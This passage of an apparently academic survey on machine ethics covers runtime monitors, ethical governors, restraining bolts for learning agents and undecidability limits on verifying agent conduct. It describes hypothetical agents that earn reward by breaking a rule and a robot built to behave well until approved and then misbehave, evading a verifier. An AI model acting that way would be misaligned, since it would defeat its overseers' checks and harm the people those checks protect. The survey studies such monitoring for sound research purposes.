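This works for the robot's own consumption, but it can't stop Tom from filling a watering can. The periodic check would at least detect a low level he caused, if it lasted long enough.

The choice between the two devices matters more when nobody can undo the damage. A late repair is good enough if the tank runs low for a few minutes, but it won't help once the robot has walked in on Tom in the bathroom, so the designer should use a metarule for that prohibition.

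### A constraint that drops the wrong goals

Costantini quotes Kristin Rozier's remark that specifying what to monitor is "the biggest bottleneck" to using runtime verification. One of Costantini's own constraints shows how easily a specification can go wrong. It is for agents that form new goals as they learn, and it should make them drop any goal that conflicts with the designer's intentions or the user's interests. The paper prints it as:

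```
ALWAYS   goal(G), not designer_specified(G) OR not user_approved(G)
    ÷  drop(G)
```

This looks right if one reads the `÷` sign as "then". But under the paper's definition of these constraints, the agent carries out the repair when the condition does *not* hold. Suppose the robot has two goals, one that the designer specified and Tom approved, and one that it picked up by itself:

| Goal | Does the condition hold? | With ALWAYS, as printed | With NEVER |
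|---|---|---|---|
| Bring Tom his tablet (specified and approved) | No | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Order extra sedatives (neither) | Yes | Keeps it | Drops it |

As printed, the constraint makes the agent drop exactly the goals it should keep. Replacing ALWAYS with NEVER corrects this. Another constraint in the paper, meant to make a robot recharge every six hours, has the same fault. It makes recharging a goal when the last recharge was *less* than six hours ago, instead of when a recharge is overdue. The temperature constraint is correct, and so is one that uses NEVER to make an agent retry goals it hasn't achieved but still could.

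A designer who tested the constraint on one good goal would find this mistake immediately. The OR in the condition could cause a less obvious problem. Suppose Tom asks the robot to water his plants, a goal its designer never thought of. Even with NEVER, the robot would drop this goal, because it fails one of the two tests. Costantini may want this, but also asks for conformity to the specification "or however adherence to user approval", which suggests that Tom's approval should be enough. In that case the condition needs AND. Testing the two goals in the table wouldn't reveal the difference, since one passes both tests and the other fails both.

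### What the experiment measured

Costantini implemented the approach in DALI, an agent language that extends Prolog, and ran an experiment to show that the constraints don't slow an agent down. The task was to manage a queue of requests without duplicates, so that customers couldn't repeat a request while an earlier one was waiting. A test program generated up to 500 random numbers, added them to the queue and then removed them. Costantini timed a DALI version and a plain Prolog version. The Prolog version was slightly faster with few items, but the DALI version was faster with many. Costantini concludes that the new constructs are expressive and improve efficiency.

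The printed programs don't support that conclusion, because neither contains an A-ILTL constraint. Both prevent duplicates with an ordinary lookup before they add an item. The Prolog program searches a list, and the DALI program searches its record of past actions. The timings therefore compare two ways of storing a queue. (The 500 also refers to attempts to add an item, not to the length of the queue. The programs draw numbers from 1 to 300, so a queue without duplicates can't hold 500 of them.)

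The experiment also didn't test how often an agent can feasibly check itself. Costantini left out the checking frequency because it would have been too complicated to reproduce in Prolog. The task didn't involve an ethical decision either, although preventing repeated requests is meant to be fair to customers.

Costantini's theoretical estimate is more informative about how long checking takes. For each constraint, the agent has to retrieve it from memory, decide whether it currently applies, evaluate its condition, and determine whether it is violated. The total time grows in proportion to the number of constraints. If each one took a millisecond, an agent with 200 of them would need a fifth of a second for every round of checks. That is negligible if the agent checks every ten minutes, but checking twice a second would take up 40 percent of its time. Costantini therefore advises designers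 to keep the number of constraints low and to choose the frequency of checks carefully.

### Monitors and governors outside the agent

Other researchers keep the monitor separate from the agent. One method uses *trace expressions*, which describe the sequences of events that an agent is allowed to produce. The monitor follows the events as they happen and reports any that the expression doesn't allow at that point. According to *On the Enactability of Agent Interaction Protocols* (2019), trace expressions were first designed for monitoring systems of several agents, and can describe patterns that even context-free grammars, the kind that define most programming languages, cannot. For example, a trace expression could require a robot to take out a number of tablets, then hand over the same number, then record the same number, a rule that ordinary temporal logic can't express because it can't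 count in this way.

Costantini reports that the time to check a trace expression usually grows only in proportion to the number of events. But an external monitor may miss some events. Researchers have added probabilities to trace expressions to deal with such gaps, and *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) continues this work.

Unlike a monitor, an ethical governor can stop an action before the agent carries it out. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the first one, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues designed for autonomous weapons. It is a separate module that checks each proposed use of lethal force and vetoes any that would violate a prohibition or leave an obligation unmet under the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If an attack passes, the governor looks for the combination of weapon,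 targeting pattern and release position that is most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage. Arkin later adapted the design to health care, where the governor monitors conversations between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver.

A governor of this kind can report which constraint blocked an action, which *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) counts as an advantage. The same survey says that no known ethical governor could work out whether an attack is proportionate, although Arkin's was meant to ensure that attacks were. Judging proportionality requires both estimating the damage and deciding how much damage the military aim would justify.

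*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that the governor can apply its rules only after something has classified the people in view as soldiers or civilians. Even humans find this classification extremely difficult when fighters don't wear uniforms. Every agent that acts on beliefs has this problem, but it is especially serious when a mistaken belief leads to someone's death.

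Governors can also miss harm that builds up gradually. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) points out that they assess individual actions or short plans. If Tom's robot reminded him about a tablet forty times in one afternoon, a governor that assessed each reminder separately might allow them all. The paper proposes adding a running total of how far an agent's behaviour has departed from what is acceptable.

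### Supervising an agent that learns

These methods don't require the agent to be logic-based. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues added a logical filter to a program that had already learned to play Pac-Man. They used the ghost-sparing version of the game on which Hatschka and colleagues later tested their rules. Before each move, the supervisor translates the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into logical facts, and a theorem prover works out which moves the norms forbid. The program then chooses the best of the remaining moves. If every move breaks a norm, the supervisor scores each one by the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates. The program chooses among the moves with the highest score, and the supervisor saves a report.

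A player that had learned to hunt ghosts ate an average of 0.89 blue and 0.81 orange ghosts per game without the supervisor, and none in 100 games with it. Its average score fell from about 1,504 to 1,212 because it no longer earned points for ghosts, but it won slightly more often.

In another test, the norms protected only the blue ghost, and Pac-Man ate it about once in 100 games. Ghosts become edible only after Pac-Man eats a power pellet. One cause of the violations was that Pac-Man can eat a pellet and the ghost in the same move, so the prohibition did not yet apply when the supervisor checked that move. Neufeld and colleagues compare this to an agent that does something unethical because it cannot recognise the act as unethical. The violation reports helped them identify four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply. They added a norm to keep Pac-Man away from those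 places, and it ate no blue ghosts in the next 100 games. The average score fell from about 1,414 to 1,336.

A *restraining bolt* instead influences what the agent learns. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, took the name from a device in *Star Wars* that limits what a droid can do. Their bolt has its own sensors and a specification in temporal logic. During training, the agent receives extra rewards for satisfying the specification and information about its progress, but not the bolt's sensor data.

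In one example, a robot at a party had to serve each guest exactly one drink and one snack, without serving alcohol to minors. The robot couldn't recognise people or remember what it had given them. The bolt could do both and also estimate guests' ages. After about a minute of simulated training with two guests, the robot had learned to serve them correctly.

The bolt influences the agent through rewards and penalties rather than physically restraining it. De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that the agent will satisfy the specification, even after training. The agent may be unable to, or it may earn more reward by breaking a rule. Suppose a learning version of Tom's robot earns 10 points for delivering a tablet and loses 6 for entering the bathroom while he is there. If it has no other way to deliver the tablet, it gains 4 points by walking in on him. With a penalty of 12, it would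 lose 2 points by entering, so it would stay out.

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) presents an algorithm that calculates such penalties from a ranking of the norms. It also proves that, when the norms don't conflict, the best policy minimises violations of each norm, with later violations counting for less. This guarantee applies to the best policy, which an agent still has to learn. It is also weaker than a ban, because the minimum may not be zero.

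Their bolts punish violations instead of rewarding compliance. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, explain that an agent technically complies with a norm even when the norm doesn't apply, so an agent rewarded for compliance may drag out its task to collect more reward. They also warn against ranking norms too strictly when any activity carries some risk of breaking the most important one. If the top norm for Tom's robot were never to bump into him, and every trip out of its dock slightly increased the risk of a collision, the robot might learn to stay in the dock and never bring his tablets. Their alternative allows a large improvement on a less important norm to outweigh a slight decline on a more important one.

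### Inside or outside?

Costantini's monitor is part of the agent, so it has information that an outside observer lacks. If Tom's robot forms the goal of ordering extra sedatives, an internal constraint can make it drop the goal before acting on it. An external monitor that observes only events could not detect the problem until the robot contacted the pharmacy. An internal monitor can also start a repair that depends on the agent's plans, such as finding another way to reach a goal.

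The main risk is that the monitor shares the agent's mistakes. Costantini's constraints refer to a history that contains only what the agent has perceived and done. If the door sensor fails and the robot wrongly believes that Tom is in the kitchen, it will enter the bathroom and still pass its internal check. De Giacomo and colleagues' bolt has separate sensors, so it could detect such errors if those sensors work.

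Learning creates another risk. Costantini describes the constraints as a conceptually separate layer, but designers can write them in the agent's own program, which may change as the agent learns. Costantini also suggests that an agent could use self-checks to refuse behaviour its designer built in, if that behaviour conflicts with ethical rules the agent has learned since. This would help when the designer was wrong, but if the robot learned from Tom's complaints that reminders are disrespectful, its self-check could block the reminders that keep him healthy.

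Open systems are one of Costantini's main reasons for checking agents at runtime, and they also seem to need external monitors. The designer of Tom's robot can constrain it as much as they like, but has no control over what is inside the second robot, which Tom's daughter buys. If that robot has no self-checks, or bad ones, only something outside it can detect its mistakes.

A separate monitor may also be easier to verify, since engineers can examine it without examining the whole agent. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (2026) describes a monitor for groups of language-model agents, with a machine-checked proof that the monitor's code matches its specification. According to the paper, most monitors in use have no such proof. An error in one of them could go unnoticed for a long time, because when a monitor reports nothing, engineers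 can't tell whether it missed a violation or there was none.

Tom's robot could use both approaches. Internal constraints could remove unwanted goals, and a separate device with its own motion sensor in the bathroom could stop the robot's wheels whenever it started to enter while someone was inside. The device would work even if the door sensor failed. But it would also keep the robot out if the person inside had fallen, unless its designer had given it a way to recognise an emergency.

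## Are there questions about an agent's conduct that no checker can decide?

The second robot that Tom's daughter buys could contain any program. Before letting it into the house, she might want a checker that could determine from any robot's program whether the robot would ever do something wrong. Mathematicians proved decades ago that no checker can do this for every program. Such proofs don't show that ethical governors are impossible, or that machines cannot be moral, although some researchers draw these conclusions from them.

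### Programs that may never stop

Some programs finish, and others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, which of the two will happen. Suppose such a program existed, called `halts`. A programmer could then write another, `contrary`, which reads the text of a program and uses `halts` to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, `contrary` loops forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When `contrary` is given its own text, it therefore loops if `halts` predicts that it will stop, and stops if `halts` predicts that it will loop. `halts` is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Running a program doesn't solve the problem, because a program that has run for a year may still stop later.

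Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it. The standard proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces, puts an arbitrary program inside another one. The combined program runs the inner program first and, if that stops, then behaves in a way that has the property. A checker for the property could therefore determine whether the inner program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

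Rice's theorem is about programs that take an input and compute a result, whereas a robot keeps running and responding to its surroundings. *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) adapts the proof to robots. It describes a robot that behaves well while running 100 steps of a hidden program in each cycle of sensing, planning and acting. If the hidden program ever stops, the robot switches to bad behaviour. The robot always responds promptly, but deciding whether it will always behave well means deciding whether the hidden program runs forever, which no checker can do for every program. This version of the proof assumes that the robot's memory can grow without limit.

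### The engineer and the guard

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) presents the halting problem as a moral choice. An engineer with a criminal past, who says she has reformed, delivers software to control a railway switch, along with its complete source code. The software might be sabotaged so that, on a certain date or after a certain series of signals, it sends a train onto a track where people are working. A robot guard must release her if the software is safe for every possible input, and keep her in custody if it isn't.

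No algorithm can make the right choice in this dilemma for every program the engineer might deliver, even though one option is clearly right and the code determines which. In most moral dilemmas, by contrast, both options are bad or the agent lacks some information.

Englert and colleagues then let her promise that the software always responds in time proportional to the length of its input. This rules out infinite loops but doesn't make the guard's task possible. She could still hide a program in the software and have it run for as many steps as there are signals in the input. If the hidden program stops within those steps, the software diverts the train. Some input then causes a crash if and only if the hidden program would eventually stop, which no algorithm can always determine.

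The guard could test every possible input, starting with the shortest. This would eventually reveal any sabotage, but if the software were safe, the tests would never end and an innocent engineer would stay in custody forever. Englert and colleagues sensibly recommend requiring producers instead to supply a specification and a computer-checkable proof that their software meets it. A computer can check each step of a finished proof even when no algorithm could be relied on to find one.

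The thought experiment shows that every possible guard fails on some program, but not that any particular program is beyond checking. Englert and colleagues leave open whether such failures are rare. The thought experiment also depends on inputs of unlimited length. A real switch controller has fixed memory, so it has finitely many states. A guard could in principle examine them all, although there might be too many for this to be practical.

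### A robot that does the opposite

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's main theorem doesn't depend on unlimited memory or the halting problem. Suppose Tom has two robots of the same model. One is outside the bathroom while he is inside, and the other can send it either the ethical message "wait" or the unethical message "go in".

An observer has a module that predicts whether the message a sender chooses will be ethical, given both robots' programs and the receiver's current state and situation. The theorem covers any *non-trivial* property, meaning that in at least one of a list of exceptional situations, every robot could send a message that has the property or one that lacks it. For such a property, no feasible deterministic module predicts correctly for all robots. A feasible module's time and memory are limited in proportion to what a robot can handle, and a deterministic module always gives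 the same output for the same inputs.

The proof assumes that such a module exists and uses it to build a robot that makes it fail:

1. A programmer writes a robot program called A. Before it advises a robot outside the bathroom, A reads that robot's program.
2. A asks the module, "If a robot with this program advised another robot of the same kind in this situation, would its message be ethical?"
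3. If the answer is yes, A sends "go in". If the answer is no, A sends "wait".
4. Now let one robot running A advise another robot running A. The question in step 2 is then about A advising A, which is exactly what is happening.
5. If the module answers yes, the message is "go in", which is unethical. If it answers no, the message is "wait", which is ethical. The module is wrong in both cases.

It makes no difference how the module works. The same contradiction would arise if it were some unknown device that no programmer could build.

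The proof does rely on several assumptions:

- Robots can read the programs and current states of the robots they advise.
- They can call the observer's module and receive its answer before they act.
- In the exceptional situations, the message depends only on the sender's program and on the receiver's program, state and situation.
- The module must answer yes or no, and be right about every robot that anyone could program.
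- Programmers are free to combine pieces of code, so nothing stops them from building A.

### How far does the theorem reach?

Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying a particular agent. A proof about a single program can cover everything the program might do, given the proof's assumptions. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) suggests that students use the theorem to assess claims about verifying "aligned" AI, because such guarantees "can never be total", but that limit applies to a checker that must accept arbitrary programs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) more carefully notes that worst-case results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

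Engineers can also restrict which programs they allow. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) point out in a follow-up paper, *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, that the question is decidable when finite-state machines can describe both the robot's behaviour and the property. Model checkers make use of this. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI systems only from operations already proved safe. They also want every system to halt after a finite number of steps. Halting would not be enough by itself, since the software in Englert and colleagues' example always finishes quickly.

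A module that may answer "unknown" also escapes the contradiction. When A asks about itself, the module can answer "unknown" without being wrong, whatever A then does. A cautious owner could refuse to use any robot that received this answer. Rice's theorem still implies that a checker that never errs must leave some programs undecided, and a checker that always answered "unknown" would never err but would be useless. Refusing can also do harm, since it keeps an innocent engineer in custody and would keep a robot out of the bathroom when Tom had fallen.

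Observing a robot before approving it does not solve the general problem either. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen consider a verifier that reads a robot's program, tests the robot in situations of its choice, and announces a verdict. They construct a robot that behaves well until it learns the verdict, then starts to misbehave if it was approved and behaves well forever if it was rejected. A monitor that continued after the verdict would detect the change.

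### Are ethical governors impossible?

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann conclude from their 2021 theorem that observers cannot in general rely on an ethical governor, by which they mean a module that can verify that the interactions of any given robots will always be ethical. In their 2022 paper, they make the stronger claim that the results rule out "the existence of so-called ethical governors", citing Arkin's design.

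But Arkin's governor examines an action that the agent has already proposed, so it doesn't have to predict what the agent will choose. In the proof, "go in" is unethical and "wait" is ethical no matter which robot sends them, so a governor could judge the message by reading it. Robot A could still consult the module and perversely choose "go in", but the governor would block the message. If A then proposed something else, the governor would check that too. The theorem therefore rules out a module that can predict the choices of every agent, but not a governor that can block each unethical action before it is carried out.

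Such a governor can still face undecidable questions. Whether installing new software is ethical may depend on everything the software will later do, which puts the governor in the same position as the guard with the engineer. The governor could refuse to install anything that comes without a proof, as Englert and colleagues recommend. This difficulty doesn't arise for a message at a bathroom door.

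### Questions that take too long

A checker that can always find the answer may still take too long to be useful. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel studied how hard it is to judge a plan that an agent has already made in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019). They tested their definitions on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a big man off a footbridge into its path.

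| Principle | What the checker must examine | Difficulty | Pull the lever? | Push the man? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | The moral label on each action | Linear time | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Do no harm | Every way of leaving out some of the actions | co-NP-complete | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Do no harm as a means | Every way of removing a harmful effect from some of the actions | co-NP-complete | Permitted | Forbidden |
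| Double effect | The same, plus some quick checks | co-NP-complete | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Utilitarianism | Every outcome the agent could have reached | PSPACE-complete | Permitted | Permitted |
| Asimov's first law | Every other plan that might avoid the harm | PSPACE-complete | Forbidden | Forbidden |

"Linear time" means that a plan twice as long takes about twice as long to judge. For a co-NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly confirm a counterexample, but no known method always finds one quickly. PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but researchers generally believe they can take even longer to solve.

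The rule against causing harm is hard to check because actions can cause harm in combination. Suppose a robot vacuums at night and also turns on the radio, and Tom wakes up. Either noise would have woken him, so leaving out just one action makes no difference, and testing them one at a time would suggest that neither caused the harm. The checker also has to try leaving out both. A plan with *n* actions has 2^n combinations to consider.

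Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this kind of growth with a salad bar. Some ingredients taste good separately but awful together, so finding the best salad means considering every combination. At one combination a second, 30 ingredients take about 34 years. At a billion a second, 50 ingredients take 13 days and 60 take about 37 years. (Stenseke mistakenly gives the last figure as 37 billion years.) A checker that tried every combination of actions in a plan with as many actions, at the same speed, would take about as long.

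How much this matters depends on the length of the plan. A plan of ten actions has only 1,024 combinations, which a household robot could check quickly. The results also describe the worst case, and many ordinary plans may be much easier. Engineers routinely use temporal logic, for example, even though Stenseke's survey lists one of its basic problems, deciding whether a formula is always true, as PSPACE-complete.

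Deontology is the easiest principle to check in Lindner and colleagues' scheme because a designer has already labelled each action as good, bad or neutral. Berreby and colleagues object to this practice. If a designer wants the program to work out the causes of harm for itself, the checks take longer.

Stenseke also reviews problems in prediction, learning and cooperation, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". Some of these problems are undecidable, such as planning without a time limit when the agent has only partial information. Stenseke advises developers to aim for the best possible behaviour with the time and information available. That seems right, and we expect the same of people.

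### Does the halting problem show that machines cannot be moral?

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) draws a much stronger conclusion, arguing that a machine facing a moral problem cannot determine in advance whether it will find a solution or search forever. One of its examples is a drone whose target is protected by human shields. The paper imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would determine beforehand whether the drone could reach a decision, and argues that the halting problem makes such a machine impossible. It maintains that a human operator would always reach a decision.

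The halting problem rules out a checker that can tell, for every possible drone program, whether it will stop. It doesn't follow that any particular drone will search forever, or that nobody can know whether it will stop. For example, an engineer could add a timer that makes the drone hold its fire if it hasn't reached a decision within two seconds. Provided the timer worked, everyone would know in advance that the drone would always decide, though it might decide badly.

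It is also unclear why a moral agent would need to know in advance whether it will find an answer. A doctor may start thinking about a difficult case without knowing whether she will ever settle it to her own satisfaction. If the patient needs treatment by noon, she stops deliberating by then and does what seems best, much as the drone does when its timer runs out.

If human thought is a kind of computation, the argument also applies to people, because no algorithm could predict for every such mind whether it would reach a decision. If it is something else, the argument still needs evidence that people can solve problems no algorithm can. Deciding under pressure is not such evidence, since a machine with a timer can do that too. Englert and colleagues say they make no claim about whether a human guard could always judge the engineer's software correctly.

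Stenseke, by contrast, applies limits on computation to people, at least as a working hypothesis. On this view, people can only do the moral thinking that realistic amounts of time and memory allow, and a moral theory meant to guide them should be revised if it demands more. The limits are then a reason to change what we ask of moral agents in general, not to exclude machines.

Even if the 2024 argument worked, it would have little bearing on logic-based agents. It covers only machines that learn their morality from the bottom up, and the paper leaves open whether machines with explicit rules could be moral.

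Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's proof can also apply to a human judge. Suppose Tom's daughter has to announce whether a robot will send "wait" or "go in", and the robot hears her before it chooses. If it is programmed to send the opposite of what she announces, she will always be wrong, however well she understands its program and however good her moral judgment is. She can still tell it not to send "go in".

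## What happens when the agent meets something its rules did not foresee?

A governor can stop a robot from entering a room, but somebody first has to state when entering is wrong. Suppose Tom's robot must not enter his bedroom uninvited:

```
forbidden(enter(bedroom)) :- not invited.
```

This works until Tom falls beside his bed and shouts for help. The designer adds an exception for shouts. A week later the robot bursts in because someone is screaming in a film Tom is watching, so the exception needs an exception of its own. After a few months the rule looks like this:

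```
forbidden(enter(bedroom)) :- not invited, not emergency.
emergency :- shout(bedroom), not television_on(bedroom).
emergency :- smoke(bedroom).
emergency :- after(11:00), not seen_today(tom).
```

The rule is still wrong, because the robot will ignore Tom's shouts if he falls while the television is on. Even the word "invited" causes trouble, since Tom may say "come in" to his nurse or in his sleep, and his four-year-old grandson may invite the robot in while Tom is dressing.

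A rule holds only under conditions that nobody can list in full, which the computer scientist John McCarthy named the *qualification problem*. In a stock example, turning the key starts a car if there is fuel in the tank, the battery works and no potato is blocking the exhaust pipe, a condition few programmers would foresee.

### What an action leaves unchanged

The *frame problem* concerns the effects of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue, then moves it from the house to the garden. Anyone would conclude that it is now blue and in the garden, but in classical logic only its position follows, because the rules do not exclude the possibility that moving the object changed its colour.

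The programmer can add *frame axioms*, which state that moving an object does not change its colour and that painting it does not change its position. But most actions leave most facts unchanged, so a robot with 40 actions and 500 facts to track would need almost 20,000 of these axioms. Researchers instead use a default, the *common sense law of inertia*, under which a fact stays as it was unless there is evidence that something changed it. If someone later realises that moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour, they can add that exception without rewriting anything else. Researchers took years to find a logic that handled such defaults properly, but according to the encyclopedia, the technical problem is more or less solved. Berreby and colleagues' ethical programs rely on one of the solutions.

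The designer still has to decide which facts persist until an event changes them. This assumption of inertia suits colours better than permissions. Suppose Tom invites the robot in at nine to open the curtains. If no event in the program ends an invitation, the robot will still count as invited at midnight. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, mentions that pressing a switch changes whether a lamp is lit and that selling the lamp changes who owns it. A robot with a camera can correct a mistake about whether the lamp is lit, but not about who owns it, because the lamp looks the same after a sale.

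Philosophers have taken the frame problem to be about relevance. When a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard, it has to update its belief about where the cup is, but not its belief about the room temperature. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. Many programs update only the facts that directly concern the robot's goal, which saves time but may miss the spoon. What counts as relevant also depends on the task. A robot making tea has to register that the cup is ready to fill, while one cleaning the cupboard has to register that the shelf is clear. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress here, since a program that uses context to select relevant facts must first recognise the context, which also depends on relevant facts.

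It would be unfair to demand that a robot foresee every consequence of its actions, since people overlook some too. But its designer still has to decide how far the robot should search for consequences.

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs describes a robot with one ethical rule, that it is wrong to knock down a tower of drink cans that does not belong to its operator. The robot correctly refuses an order to knock down someone else's red tower. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight ahead, and it drives through the cans because it has no rule connecting driving forward with knocking things down. The programmer can add that rule, but the operator can then topple a neighbouring tower onto the red one. If the programmer somehow added every such rule, the robot might spend so long checking for tricks that it could do little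 else.

### Two definitions of "safe"

Tom comes home from hospital with an oxygen machine. On his birthday, his daughter asks the robot to light the candles on his cake. The robot has a list of fire hazards, including gas leaks and spilled petrol, but nobody has added oxygen, which makes fires burn much more fiercely. Its designer could have defined "safe" in either of two ways:

```
lenient:   safe(A) :- not hazard(A).
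strict:    safe(A) :- -hazard(A).
```

The lenient rule uses negation as failure. The strict rule uses explicit negation, written with a minus sign, so it needs proof that there is no hazard.

| What is in the room | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Spilled petrol | Refuses | Refuses |
| Only things on record as harmless near a flame | Lights the candles | Lights the candles |
| The oxygen machine, with no record | Lights the candles | Refuses |
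| A new vase, with no record | Lights the candles | Refuses |

Under the lenient rule, the robot looks for gas and petrol, finds neither, and concludes that lighting the candles is safe. Every step follows from its program, so it has a valid proof of a false conclusion. A model checker could confirm that the robot never lights a flame unless it believes it is safe to do so. If Tom's daughter asked why, the robot would truthfully reply that it had no evidence of a hazard.

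The strict rule prevents the fire but makes the robot nearly useless. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested robots in simulated houses that contained 52 objects on average. In such a house, the robot might need 52 records before it could light a candle. Some things are dangerous only in combination, such as bleach and certain other cleaning products, and 52 objects form 1,326 pairs. If someone bought a vase, the rule could also stop the robot from bringing Tom his tablets.

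Neither rule distinguishes the oxygen machine from the vase, because the robot knows equally little about both. Designers can at least choose a rule based on the stakes, using the strict one for flames and the lenient one for dusting. That seems sensible, but they must know in advance which kinds of action could do serious harm.

### "Excessive", "reasonable" and "practically possible"

Some rules fail because their words have no sharp boundaries. Suppose the robot must not make excessive noise at night. Running a vacuum cleaner outside Tom's door is clearly excessive and a faint click is not, but there is no exact volume at which noise becomes excessive. The designer may choose a limit of 45 decibels because a program can check it. That limit allows the robot to hum beside Tom's bed all night at 44 decibels but forbids it to shout "Fire!" Whether noise is excessive depends on its purpose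 as well as its volume, and the limit covers only volume. "Reasonable" is even harder to turn into something a program can check, because it can depend on almost anything about the situation.

Traffic rules are full of imprecise terms. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers not to join a road until there is a gap large enough for them to do so safely. A self-driving car needs a figure for the gap, and the right figure depends on the speed of the traffic, the weather and how quickly the car accelerates.

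Alves, Dennis and Fisher, in *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, start from a German ethics code under which self-driving cars should prevent accidents "wherever this is practically possible". In their design, an ethical agent advises the agent that drives the car, using fixed scores:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Other road users are safe | 10 |
| The passengers are safe | 10 |
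| The car obeys the traffic rules | 9 |
| Minor damage to the car | −1 |
| Minor damage to something else, such as a road sign | −2 |

Alves and colleagues give an example in which the car has a green light but a pedestrian is hurrying across. They count stopping at a green light as breaking a traffic rule. Braking scores 10 because it keeps the pedestrian safe, and driving on scores 9 because it obeys the rule, so the agent recommends braking.

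That is the right answer, but the scores do not define "practically possible". They leave out how likely it is that the car can stop in time. They also still contain the words "safe" and "minor", so another part of the system has to decide whether a pedestrian two metres from the car is safe. Fuzzy rules like Dyoub and Lisi's have the same limitation.

### When a symbol has the wrong meaning

To apply a rule, an agent must recognise the things the rule's words refer to, and modern robots often use a neural network for this. Sensors can fail, but a network can also learn the wrong meaning for a word while still making correct decisions. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls this second problem a *reasoning shortcut*.

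In one example, a network takes images from a car's camera and outputs symbols such as `pedestrian` and `red_light`. A logical rule makes the car stop if the network outputs either symbol. The training labels show only whether the car should have stopped, not what was in each image. A network that outputs `red_light` for every pedestrian therefore still makes the right decisions. More training images would not necessarily help, even if they included every combination of lights and pedestrians, because the correct and incorrect symbols lead to the same decisions.

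The error appears when someone uses the network with another rule. An ambulance may pass a red light in an emergency, but it must still stop for people in the road:

| Scene | Symbol the network reports | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, empty road | `red_light` | Stops, correctly | Drives on, correctly |
| Pedestrian in the road | `red_light` | Stops, correctly | Drives on, wrongly |

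Even the ordinary car gives a false explanation, because it reports a red light when it has stopped for a person. Verification is also less reliable, because a proof that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true gives no assurance about actual pedestrians if the network uses that symbol for something else.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a network has to read three handwritten digits, guided only by the rule that the first two must add up to the third. The network can satisfy this rule by reading every digit as 0.

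People can reduce the risk by labelling the objects in the training images, but this takes a lot of work, and one reason to combine networks with logic is to avoid that work. Tom's robot could make the same kind of mistake. If a network learned the meaning of `invited` only from examples of when the robot should have entered, and Tom's door was always open on those occasions, the network might learn that an open door is an invitation.

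### Can any list of principles be complete?

Some philosophers would object to the robot's rules even if every word in them were precise. Moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is probably the best known, argue that no finite set of principles captures what matters morally, because the same fact can count for an act in one case and against it in another. For example, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if you learn that they stole it from a library.

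Similarly, the robot normally has a reason to stay out of Tom's bedroom if he hasn't invited anyone in. But if his grandchildren want its help surprising him with a birthday breakfast in bed, the lack of an invitation is part of what makes it a treat.

The philosopher John Horty replies in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) that reasons can vary in this way and still follow principles, provided the principles are defaults. If "Return what you borrow" is a default, learning of the theft can cancel it in this case without refuting it in general. This seems right, and it means particularists need more than examples of reasons that change. But it doesn't show that anyone can write all the defaults, because someone has to supply each exception, and few designers would foresee a case like the birthday breakfast.

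The objection is less serious for a robot with a narrow job. For example, a machine that only dispenses tablets needs ethical principles only for that task. The objection becomes more serious with every new thing the robot can do.

### Defaults, revised beliefs and checks

Default reasoning lets an agent act without first ruling out every exception, such as a potato in the exhaust pipe, and lets designers add exceptions as they discover them. But the agent treats any exception it doesn't recognise as a normal case, as happened with the oxygen machine. Designers often discover an exception only after the robot has got it wrong.

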